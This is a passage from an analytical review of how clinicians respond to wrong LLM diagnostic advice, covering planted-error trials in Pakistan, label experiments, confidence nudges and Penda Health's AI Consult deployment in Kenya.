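The preprint concludes that wrong recommendations worsen physicians' diagnostic performance. But no group worked without AI, so the gap between groups could reflect both harm from wrong advice and help from good advice. The wrong advice did no harm in the altered cases if physicians without AI would have scored 62% on them, but it caused the whole gap if they would have scored 85%. The same team's companion trial of LLM access gives some evidence of how much good advice helps, but it can't show how these physicians would have scored on these cases without AI.

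Some of the physicians' mistakes might also have matched the planted errors by coincidence. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that physicians' errors matched the AI's wrong suggestion in 56.9% of cases when the physicians saw it and in 40.4% when they did not. Such coincidences were probably rarer in the Pakistani trial because the researchers chose errors they thought doctors could catch.

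The trial also had no untrained group, so it can't show whether, or by how much, training reduced the effect of wrong advice. It shows only that physicians were still susceptible after 20 hours of training. The team has since tested another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

Half of the cases had wrong advice, probably a far higher share than clinicians would see with a good system. If a system gave wrong advice in 10% of cases, and each instance lowered accuracy by 23 points compared with right advice, average accuracy would be 2.3 points lower than with perfect advice. If perfect advice raised clinicians' accuracy by 10 points, the system would still raise it by 7.7 points. This assumes that clinicians catch rare errors as often as they caught these frequent ones, which is uncertain.

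Finally, the study used vignettes instead of real patients. In a vignette, someone else has already collected and selected the findings, and the physician can't go back to the bedside to check one. No test result arrives the next morning to expose a mistake. Because accepting a suggestion too quickly harmed nobody, some participants may also have been less careful than they would be at work.

### The reply: any wrong suggestion can mislead a doctor

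In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argue that the effect resembles the influence of any wrong information, including a colleague's mistaken opinion. On this view, the trial measured an old weakness in diagnostic reasoning, and the LLM was just a new source of error. They say the aim should be calibrated trust, or trust that matches how reliable the advice is.

The disagreement is mainly about why doctors accept wrong advice. A physician who accepts a wrong suggestion from GPT-4o without checking it has shown automation bias as this field defines it, even if they would have accepted the same suggestion from a colleague. But the cause affects the remedy. Teaching doctors about the machine's weaknesses should help if they defer because the advice comes from a machine. If they defer to any plausible suggestion, having them write down their own diagnosis before hearing anyone else's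 may work better.

Doctors can mislead other doctors. Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, asked 44 physicians at a Swiss hospital to assess a mannequin that simulated a patient having a heart attack. The patient told some of them that his family doctor suspected a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The others heard only that the family doctor considered it an emergency. Of the physicians who heard no diagnosis, 95% recognized the heart attack, compared with 65% of those who heard the wrong one. Among medical students in the same scenario, the figures were 92% and 27%.

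The Swiss physicians' loss of 30 points is close to the 29-point difference estimated for the top diagnosis in the altered Pakistani cases. The similarity supports the reply, but it may be partly a coincidence. Meyer and colleagues compared wrong advice with no advice, so their figure estimates harm directly, whereas the Pakistani figure also includes the benefit of good advice to the other group. Every physician in the Swiss wrong-diagnosis group heard the suggestion, while about 30% in Pakistan did not consult theirs. The Swiss result also rests on one case, and the researchers stopped recruiting physicians early because the difference was already clear, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

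The students' behaviour suggests how a wrong suggestion can lead to a wrong diagnosis. Those who got the diagnosis wrong asked a median of two questions about the chest pain, compared with four among those who got it right. Students who knew that a certain kind of pain is typical of a heart attack were not noticeably more likely to ask about it. Clinicians can likewise learn from a course that LLMs make mistakes and still not look for one in the case in front of them, which may be why the Pakistani physicians' training did not fully protect them.

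The Swiss trial also shows that a wrong diagnosis does not always put the patient in danger. Of the 23 physicians who heard the wrong suggestion, 21 recognized the heart attack or ordered an electrocardiogram, which would probably have revealed it. The Pakistani scoring scheme gave some credit for sensible next steps, but much more for the top diagnosis. A physician who chose the wrong diagnosis but the right test would therefore have lost most of the points, even though the patient might have been safe in a clinic with the equipment.

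A wrong suggestion from a doctor does not always mislead. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022) gave Dutch medical interns six written cases in the form of referral letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested the right diagnosis, two suggested a wrong one and two suggested none. Among the 39 interns in the main analysis, average accuracy was 51% with a wrong suggestion and 46% with no suggestion, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Any suggestion, right or wrong, led interns to consider fewer alternatives. Zwaan is the senior author of this experiment, and its result counts against a broad version of the reply's argument.

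Staal and colleagues propose that the interns may have resisted wrong suggestions because they were inexperienced and reasoned through each case step by step. But the interns were also wrong about half of the time without any suggestion, so there were fewer correct answers for a wrong suggestion to change. The Pakistani physicians who received good advice got 90.5% of their top diagnoses right, although some of those correct answers depended on the advice. The Swiss and Dutch experiments suggest that wrong advice from a doctor can be as damaging as the planted errors, but that its effect varies widely with the case and the reader.

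A source's track record might also affect trust in people and machines differently. People are thought to grow more complacent about a machine as it proves reliable. *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* describes an experiment in which residents (doctors in specialist training) read written cases with suggested diagnoses. They accepted no more wrong suggestions after a run of correct ones than they did without it. The Pakistani vignettes came in random order, so the same check is possible there by comparing physicians who happened to see good advice first with those who saw an error first. But with only six cases and 22 physicians who saw errors, this comparison could detect only a very large difference.

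### The same advice under two labels

None of these experiments distinguishes between the two explanations, because the human and AI suggestions concerned different cases and went to different doctors. Distinguishing between them would require giving doctors the same wrong advice, labelled at random as coming from an AI system or from a person.

Gaube and colleagues ran this comparison with chest X-rays. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine from the United States and Canada. Each participant looked at eight cases with written advice, which was right in six and wrong in two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but half of the participants believed it came from an AI system and the rest believed it came from an experienced radiologist.

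Wrong advice lowered accuracy sharply under both labels. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label made no statistically significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the supposed AI advice as lower in quality, but they still followed it. Some physicians were much easier to mislead than others. 42% of the internal and emergency physicians and 28% of the radiologists gave a wrong diagnosis in both of their cases with wrong advice.

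This is the best evidence for the reply, but it does not settle the question for LLMs. The AI advice was a human expert's text labelled as AI, so the experiment tested only the effect of the label. It did not test an LLM's ability to produce pages of fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis and answer follow-up questions about it. The lack of a statistically significant difference between the labels also doesn't prove that they had equal effects, because the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Like the Pakistani trial, it had no group without advice, so it can't show how much of the gap was harm.

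The label did matter in a later experiment that used the same materials but gave only correct advice. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports that physicians were more accurate when they thought the advice came from an AI system than from a radiologist. If they were more willing to follow an AI system when it was right, they might also be more willing to follow it when it was wrong, but this experiment could not test that. Participants in the earlier experiment had also seen wrong advice, which may have made them more cautious.

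A trial in Pakistan could test both explanations by giving one group of physicians the flawed recommendations labelled as GPT-4o's, a second group the same text labelled as a senior colleague's opinion, and a third group no advice. If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, the first two groups should do worse than the third by about the same amount. If physicians defer to AI more than to a colleague, the group that sees the GPT-4o label should do worst. In a health system with a strong hierarchy, the senior colleague label might instead do more harm. The trial would need many more than 44 physicians, because the difference between the two labels is likely to be much smaller than the harm from the wrong advice itself.

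### Calibrated trust and shared mistakes

The trial shows the harm from planted errors more clearly than it shows whether physicians' trust in the AI was calibrated. A physician who ignored all advice would avoid every planted error but lose the benefit of the correct recommendations. Even in the group without planted errors, about one in ten top diagnoses was wrong. Some physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis may have rejected good advice and others may not have read it, but the published averages do not separate these cases.

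Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu set out a framework with four zones of interaction between clinicians and AI. One of its dimensions is close to what Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, call error overlap, or how often the clinician and the model are wrong about the same cases. Amoei and colleagues propose that a hospital measure this before it adopts an LLM. Clinicians and the model would separately diagnose the same set of the hospital's own cases. The hospital would then sort the cases into the same four groups as in the 100-case example and count those where both are wrong and neither can correct the other.

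The worked example has 1,000 cases. Only the clinician is wrong in 8% of them, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, so the clinician is wrong in 9.5% overall and the model in 7.5%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong in only about 0.7% of cases (9.5% × 7.5%). The overlap in the example is about twice that, so the model can correct fewer of the clinician's mistakes than its overall accuracy suggests.

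These figures describe the clinician and the model working separately, and the overlap can grow when they work together. Amoei and colleagues interpret the Pakistani result this way, since the planted errors were meant to be mistakes that only the model made, but they became shared mistakes when physicians accepted them. The clinician can also influence the model. In an analysis of 58 cases by Everett and colleagues, which Amoei and colleagues cite, an LLM's answer included all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A clinician who tells a chatbot what they suspect may therefore mistake a repetition of their own opinion for an independent one.

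Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own diagnosis before they see the model's, and that an independent second clinician review any disagreement. The first step is easy and should also help when a colleague makes a wrong suggestion. The second is much harder in a rural clinic with one health worker, where a disagreement might mean a phone call or a referral.

Even if doctors follow wrong advice from people and machines equally often, an LLM's errors may mislead more of them. A mistaken colleague misleads only the few doctors who ask for an opinion, while a widely used LLM could give the same wrong answer in thousands of clinics on the same day, including clinics where no one is available to question it.

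## What training, experience and confidence signals change

All the physicians in the planted-error trial in Pakistan had taken a 20-hour course on LLMs, so the trial could not show whether the course had protected them. The same team has run two other trials with trained physicians, one measuring what access to an LLM adds to their performance and the other testing an on-screen warning about doubtful advice. Studies of clinical skill and seniority come mostly from richer countries.

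### What GPT-4o added for trained physicians

The companion trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, ran from December 2024 to May 2025. It randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians in Pakistan to use conventional resources either alone or with GPT-4o, and 58 completed the study. They had 75 minutes for up to six vignettes. Physicians with GPT-4o averaged 71.4% per case, compared with 42.6% for those without it. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8 to 32.2). Both groups spent a little over ten minutes on each case, so GPT-4o did not clearly save time.

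*Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), the trial's registration, gives 2 of the roughly 23 points for each case to the best top diagnosis. The rest are for listing plausible diagnoses, findings for and against each one, and next steps, so the score is not the share of correct diagnoses. Because an LLM writes such lists quickly and thoroughly, a physician could gain many points from GPT-4o without changing the main diagnosis.

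For the same reason, the 42.6% in this trial is not comparable with the 73.3% that physicians scored in the planted-error trial, and the gap does not show that flawed advice is better than none. The planted-error trial gave the top diagnosis about 60% of the points, and half of its cases came with good advice.

GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it (95% confidence interval 5.5 to 17.5). Some physicians may have rejected good advice, and others may have asked narrow questions or copied only part of a long answer.

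The physicians outperformed the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the team's university in Lahore. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved contextual factors and red flags (warning signs of serious disease) that the AI seems to have missed. In the remaining cases, the physicians must therefore have trailed the model by more than the overall average gap. If they beat the model by 10 points in the 31%, for example, they must have trailed it by about 21 points on average in the rest.

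Always following GPT-4o would have raised the average score but lost whatever the physicians added in the 31%. Missed red flags could also matter more to a patient than an incomplete list of findings. In a real consultation the clinician would have more to add, because the notes the model reads may not include the patient's appearance or family circumstances.

### Why the trial does not measure the effect of training

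Physicians in both groups needed LLM training to enter the trial. Akhtar's registration required at least 10 hours on using ChatGPT, writing prompts and evaluating the output, and LUMS reports that all participants completed 20 hours. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to GPT-4o among trained physicians. LUMS says training in evaluating AI output is essential, and the trial's abstract also calls for AI education. That may be good advice, but the trial did not test it, and untrained physicians might have gained just as much from GPT-4o.

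To isolate the effect, researchers would need to assign both training and access at random, which would produce four groups:

Extra benefit from training = (trained with LLM − trained without LLM) − (untrained with LLM − untrained without LLM)

The companion trial measured only how much trained physicians gained from AI access, which was 27.5 points. If untrained physicians also gained 27.5 points, training would have added nothing to the benefit. If they gained 15, training would have added 12.5.

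The GPT-4 trial that Sánchez discusses is a weak substitute for the missing comparison. Access to the model raised scores there by only 2 points, but those physicians already scored 74% without it, so they had less room to improve than the Pakistani physicians. The trial also used an older model and different cases. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap in improvement.

Even the four-group trial would not show whether training reduces automation bias. For that, some physicians in both the trained and untrained groups would have to receive wrong advice:

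Protection from training = harm from wrong advice without training − harm from wrong advice with training

Teaching physicians to write better prompts may get them better answers, but it may also lead them to rely on those answers and check them less carefully. None of the experiments on training described here randomly assigned the training.

### A traffic light beside the advice

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the Pakistani team tested a nudge, a reminder at the moment of decision meant to steer behaviour without taking away any choices. The team randomly assigned 72 AI-trained physicians to see recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, with or without the nudge. Both groups worked through six vignettes, three of which had recommendations with deliberate errors. The physicians read text the researchers had prepared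 in advance and could not question the model themselves, so skill at prompting could not affect the result.

The nudge had two parts, which appeared when a physician opened the recommendation. At the top was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below was a rating of the particular recommendation, shown as a number and as a red, orange or green light. Three LLMs produced the rating: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Each stated how confident it was in the recommendation, and the system took the average:

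Rating = (Claude's confidence + Gemini's confidence + GPT-5.1's confidence) ÷ 3

- Red: the rating is below ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets.
- Orange: the rating is at or above that accuracy but below 100%.
- Green: the rating is 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the test sets is 85%. Confidence ratings of 90%, 80% and 70% average 80%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 97% average 99%, which gives an orange light. A green light requires ratings of 100% from all three models, and even then a standard warning stays on the screen.

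Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge probably helped, but the true effect could be trivial, large or in between. The trial used the same points scheme as the planted-error trial, according to a copy of its register entry (Syfrah, 2026). Under that scheme, physicians would gain 7.6 percentage points if they replaced a top diagnosis worth no points with the best one in about one case in eight and changed nothing else.

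The trial's abstract reports only this overall difference, without separate results for correct and wrong advice. The average gain of about 7.5 points could mean that scores rose by about 15 points on the three cases with flawed advice and did not change on the three with sound advice. It could also mean that scores rose by 20 points on the flawed cases and fell by 5 on the others, because orange lights made physicians doubt good advice.

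In a clinic where one recommendation in ten was wrong, a nudge with the first pattern would raise the average score by 1.5 points (10% × 15). A nudge with the second would lower it by 2.5 points (10% × 20 − 90% × 5), because under-reliance would cause more harm than caution prevented. The trial's register entry lists comparing the nudge's effect under different lights as one of its aims, which would help to tell these patterns apart.

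The design also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the accuracy figure alone might have made physicians more careful. If it did, a clinic could show the figure on the screen once and skip the three extra ratings per patient.

### When the models share an error

Averaging three models helps when one of them is wrong and the others are right. Suppose each model would give high confidence to one wrong recommendation in ten. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would give high confidence to the same wrong recommendation only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they always made the same mistakes, this would happen once in ten times, and the second and third models would add nothing.

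In practice, the overlap probably lies between these extremes. LLMs are trained on much of the same text, so all three may underestimate the likelihood of a disease that is common in rural Pakistan but rare in that text. One of the three raters, GPT-5.1, is also the model that gave the advice. It may well rate its own mistakes highly, which would raise the average when a red light is needed.

The trial probably understated this problem, because the researchers put the errors into the recommendations and GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes it had not made. With a natural error, the three ratings might be 100%, 90% and 80%, which average 90%. At the example threshold of 85%, the physician would see the same orange light as for most sound advice.

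The threshold compares two different quantities. ChatGPT's accuracy is the share of test questions it answers correctly, whereas the rating is the stated confidence of three models in one case. If their stated confidence is usually 95% but they are right only 80% of the time, the light will rarely turn red. A clinic that has reliable final diagnoses for its own patients could check for this by comparing them with past ratings.

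Other features of the advice, such as citations, can act as confidence signals even if nobody designed them to. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) analysed 736 answers from 46 physicians, who answered first alone and then with an LLM. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When correct advice came with a supporting citation, physicians who had been wrong switched to it 77% of the time, compared with 34% without a citation. But when the advice was wrong, physicians who had been right kept their answer only 35% of the time with a citation, compared with 92% without one.

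The harmful switch rate was 8% without a citation and 65% with one. The appropriate reliance ratio fell from about 4.3 to 1.2, so physicians were almost as ready to follow cited advice when it was wrong as when it was right. The questions with cited answers may have differed in other ways, such as difficulty, which could explain some of this. Still, the result should caution developers who add references to make advice easier to check, because a busy clinician may take a reference as proof without opening it.

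### Withholding doubtful advice

A system can hide doubtful advice instead of marking it, an approach called selective prediction. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with clinicians in hospitals across nine US states. Almost all of them practised hospital medicine, and they had a median of five years' experience. Those whose AI could withhold predictions first had to tick a box to confirm that a message deferring to them did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

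Hiding the AI's wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to about its level without AI, and clinicians treated 41% of the conditions that patients did not have. But when the AI deferred to them, clinicians still left about 11 more of every 100 real conditions untreated than they did without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the box they had ticked. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention. If the AI rated heart failure as likely and made no prediction about pneumonia, heart failure would come to mind more easily. The extra untreated conditions are omission errors. They may be more dangerous than unnecessary treatment in acute respiratory failure, where delaying antibiotics can be serious.

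Choosing which predictions to hide was easier in the experiment than it would be in a hospital, because Jabbour and colleagues used the patients' known diagnoses. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the system less perfect. A real system would not have those diagnoses and would have to use its own uncertainty estimates, so it would still display wrong predictions made with high confidence. Clinicians would then see some wrong advice, and could also be misled when the system withheld a prediction.

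The results varied with the clinicians' profession and whether they had used a decision support tool before. The table shows each group's change, in percentage points, from its work without AI on the medical conditions that the AI tended to get wrong. "Advanced practice practitioners" are nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who have shorter medical training than physicians.

| Group | Accuracy with wrong predictions | Accuracy when the AI deferred | Real conditions left untreated when the AI deferred |
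|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced practice practitioners (66) | −18 | −5 | +10 |
| Physicians (191) | −10 | −8 | +11 |
| Had used such a tool (78) | −9 | 0 | +2 |
| Had not used one (181) | −12 | −9 | +13 |

Wrong predictions did the most harm among practitioners with shorter training, and hiding those predictions helped this group most. Clinicians who had used decision support before seem to have better understood what it meant when the AI showed no prediction. But Jabbour and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, because the groups were too small. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so familiarity with the tools may not explain their results.

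Deferral could be harder to handle for a health worker alone in a rural clinic than it was for the advanced practice practitioners, who typically work under a physician's supervision and could usually ask someone about a difficult case. A system meant for isolated clinics might do better to suggest a test or a danger sign to check than to report that it has no answer.

### Clinical training and diagnostic skill

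Knowing the disease well, like training about AI, may help clinicians resist wrong advice. Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support*, examined this with 133 nurses and 77 physicians in Germany. Participants judged from photographs whether the skin at the edge of a wound was macerated (softened by too much moisture). They assessed six images alone and then six with AI recommendations. Half of the recommendations were wrong, and nobody had told the participants that the AI could make mistakes.

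Participants with a certificate in wound care agreed with the wrong recommendations 29% of the time, compared with 46% for those without one. Adjusting for diagnostic skill, profession and other factors reduced the difference to 12.5 percentage points. Physicians agreed 37.5% of the time and nurses 39.4%, but after adjustment the rate was about 9 points lower for physicians. Participants who saw more benefit in the system were more likely to agree with its mistakes. Kücking and colleagues conclude that non-specialists have the most to gain from such tools and are also the most likely to follow their errors.

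Like other agreement rates, however, this one includes mistakes that participants would have made without the AI, and people with better diagnostic skills make fewer of those. Kücking and colleagues adjusted for skill, but they estimated each person's skill from only six images. They also did not assign the certificates at random, and nurses who choose to specialize in wounds may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

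A later analysis of the same task compared how the clinician's background and the quality of the advice affected accuracy. *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) found that the odds of a correct decision were ten times higher with a correct recommendation than with a wrong one. A clinician who gets 50% of the images right with wrong advice would therefore get about 91% right with correct advice. A relevant qualification multiplied the odds by 1.4, which would raise the same clinician from 50% to only 58%. Profession made no significant difference this time. The 223 participants may overlap with the earlier 210, so the two results should not count as independent.

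If clinical knowledge offers some protection, teaching health workers about bias may not be enough. Sánchez notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do, and that correcting biases alone has had inconsistent results. A health worker who has never learned the signs of a disease can't use a warning to work out what the AI got wrong, so she can only decide whether to believe the AI.

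### Juniors and seniors

An experiment in Türkiye, which the World Bank has long classed as an upper-middle-income country, compared doctors at different stages of training. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases. For each case, the residents read a written report of the scans, rather than viewing the images, and an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had a version with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version of each case.

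The ten residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sound and 45% when it was misleading. For the ten in their fourth or fifth year, the figures were 91% and 89%. The gap among junior residents was widest when the patient had cancer and the AI underestimated the risk. In cancer cases, they chose correctly 92% of the time with sound estimates and 48% of the time (about 12 of 25 decisions) with misleading ones. In a real clinic, some of those women would have missed a biopsy they needed.

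On a five-point scale, the junior residents' median confidence in the AI's estimate was 4 when it was right and 3 when it was wrong, while the senior residents' confidence fell from 5 to 1. The juniors apparently noticed that something might be off but didn't know enough to reject the estimate. The senior group had also completed a rotation in breast imaging, so the experiment can't separate the effect of that rotation from that of more years in training. The misleading estimates differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, and seniors might have missed subtler errors.

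*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among American clinicians reading children's records. When the software suggested the wrong diagnosis, trainees were never right, while fully trained clinicians were right two-thirds of the time. But the percentages imply that only about ten decisions involved a wrong suggestion, so this is weak evidence.

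Inexperience can lead to both commission errors and under-reliance. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, an experiment on ear infections, medical students followed wrong advice most often and were also the most likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the advice was right. The least experienced physicians came next. Urging such users to trust the AI less would reduce their commission errors but increase their under-reliance.

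Less experienced clinicians also benefit a great deal when the advice is good. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* reports that LLM support raised the share of correct stroke treatment decisions from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists. Senior specialists improved less because they made fewer mistakes without it. Keeping AI from inexperienced staff would therefore deny help to the clinicians who need it most.

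None of these experiments compared physicians with clinical officers, community health extension workers or community health workers in an LMIC. The closest evidence comes from the German nurses and the American practitioners, who work in hospitals with specialists close by. Years of service may also be a poor predictor of who will catch an error. A clinical officer who has treated malaria every day for ten years may be less likely than a newly qualified physician to accept wrong AI advice about a fever, but much more likely to accept it about a breast lump.

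## Studies in working clinics in Kenya

None of those experiments included clinical officers, but clinical officers at Penda Health in Kenya have used LLM advice with real patients since February 2024. Penda is a private social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and more than 1,000 visits a day. Its tool, AI Consult, makes mistakes, so researchers did not have to add errors deliberately. Three large studies recorded what clinicians did with its advice.

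### How AI Consult works

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the automatic version, which Penda built in January 2025. It works in four steps:

1. The clinical officer types notes into the record as usual. Each time the officer leaves one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends GPT-4o the notes so far, without the patient's identity.
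2. GPT-4o checks the notes against its instructions, which include a summary of clinical guidelines, details of Penda's clinics and examples of mild and serious problems. It returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
3. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert marks a safety-critical concern and opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before going on.
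4. The officer changes the entry or leaves it as it is. A change sets off another check, which may turn the alert yellow or green.

The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to obey it, and the patient never sees it.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) gives an example of appropriate reliance. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought that a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert from the tool suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high. Njeri listened with a stethoscope, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The reliance was appropriate because Njeri examined the child before referring him.

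Penda had to adjust the alerts before clinicians could use them. In early tests, the model raised too many red alerts about details of the patient's history that Penda's clinicians do not usually record. Penda also tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Clinicians may therefore ignore advice they believe is correct because they have already told the patient something else, which would never happen with a written vignette.

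### From on-request to automatic advice

In the first version, clinicians had to click a button and choose what kind of feedback they wanted. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use of this version rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Korom and colleagues put its eventual uptake at about 60%. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar, and Obong'o and colleagues warn that overconfident clinicians will underuse any tool whose feedback they have to request. OpenAI says clinicians also skipped it because it interrupted the consultation.

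The automatic version checks every visit, so clinicians no longer decide whether to ask for advice, only whether to act on it. To track this, Penda used a "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the last check of at least one part of the notes was still red. Penda could calculate the same rate for clinicians without access because the software ran silently during their visits and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

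When the automatic version first went live, both groups left 35% to 40% of visits in red. In the first month, clinicians who could see the alerts did little better than those who could not, even though the advice now appeared automatically for every clinician with access.

### The 2025 quality-improvement study

Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics between 30 January and 18 April 2025, although the two groups they compare add up to 39,579. Penda had randomly given about half of the clinicians at each clinic access to the automatic version, and 57 clinicians in the study had it while 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. A score of 1 or 2 out of 5 counted as an error.

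From 1 March, when the main study period began, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This amounts to one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. The error rates without AI must therefore have been very high:

Error rate without AI = (1 ÷ visits per error avoided) ÷ relative reduction

- Diagnosis: (1 ÷ 18.1) ÷ 0.160 = 35%
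- Treatment: (1 ÷ 13.9) ÷ 0.127 = 57%

UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick*, a commentary from a centre for diagnostic research in San Francisco, warns that these unusual baseline rates and a non-standard way of measuring errors may have inflated the benefit. High baseline rates would inflate the number of errors avoided more than the percentage reductions. Korom and colleagues project 22,000 fewer diagnostic errors a year at Penda, but the figure would be considerably lower if the raters had been too strict.

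The raters also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of physicians on whether a visit contained a diagnostic error was only 0.23. The raters did not know which clinicians had AI, so their disagreements should have made the difference between the groups look smaller rather than created it.

But better notes could account for some of the measured reduction in errors. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with AI Consult and 490 without it. Physicians can rate a fuller note higher even if the patient received the same care. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the visits in place of the physicians, its ratings showed 21.5% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, compared with 12.7% fewer in the physicians' ratings. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that the larger effect may have arisen because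 an LLM had already assessed the notes during the visit.

### The effect of active deployment

Penda reviewed the red alerts that clinicians were leaving unresolved and found them generally sound. It then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained and promoted the tool, managers coached clinicians one to one, and Penda told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with AI Consult and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in errors also grew:

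| Type of error | Reduction in the first month (95% confidence interval) | Reduction in the main period (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6% to 17.1%) | 16.0% (6.9% to 24.2%) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0% to 11.1%) | 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) |

Besides the coaching, Penda sped up the software and revised the alerts during the first month, and clinicians had time to get used to them. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from active deployment.

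Clinicians with the tool also set off fewer red alerts when their notes were first checked. The share of their visits with at least one of these first-check alerts fell from 45% to 35%, while in the other group it stayed between 45% and 50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned from the alerts. The clinicians may have learned to treat patients better, to write notes that avoided alerts, or both.

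Active deployment could also encourage automation bias, because the left-in-red rate improves whenever a clinician clears an alert, even if the alert is wrong. The physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46% of the visits whose diagnosis check was left in red. In the other 54%, the clinician may have been right to leave the diagnosis alone, but doing so still raised the left-in-red rate. It is somewhat reassuring that none of the specific mistakes the raters looked for, such as a wrong main diagnosis or an inappropriate drug, was more common with AI Consult.

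The physicians also found diagnostic errors in 20.5% of visits whose diagnosis check ended with a green tick, and treatment errors in 33.6% of visits whose treatment check ended with one. Clinicians who take the tick as approval could make omission errors. Researchers could use Penda's silent checks to test this. Among visits that were green from the first check, they could compare clinicians who saw the tick with those who did not. A higher error rate among those who saw it would suggest that it made them less careful.

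### Unheeded alerts and patient safety

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, seven of them about patients whose clinicians had AI Consult. In three of the seven, AI Consult had issued a red or yellow alert that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had acted on it. One of these patients, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, died. AI Consult had issued several red alerts advising the clinician to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen.

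The clinician may never have seen the warnings, so this may not have been a case of under-reliance. The death occurred early in the first month, when red alerts did not appear reliably and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

In three other reports, the tool failed to suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. Penda found no report in which the advice had caused harm. But someone has to notice a problem to report it, and a wrong suggestion could easily go unnoticed if it seemed sensible to the clinician.

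### OpenAI's part in the study

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, helped analyse and report the results, and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Seven of the 18 authors worked for OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda, which developed the tool. Random assignment and blinded ratings make it harder for these interests to affect the comparison, but the interests could still affect the choice of what to measure or emphasize.

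The study's evidence on patients' health was much weaker than its evidence on errors. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered these calls.

### Harmful and helpful advice in the 2026 safety study

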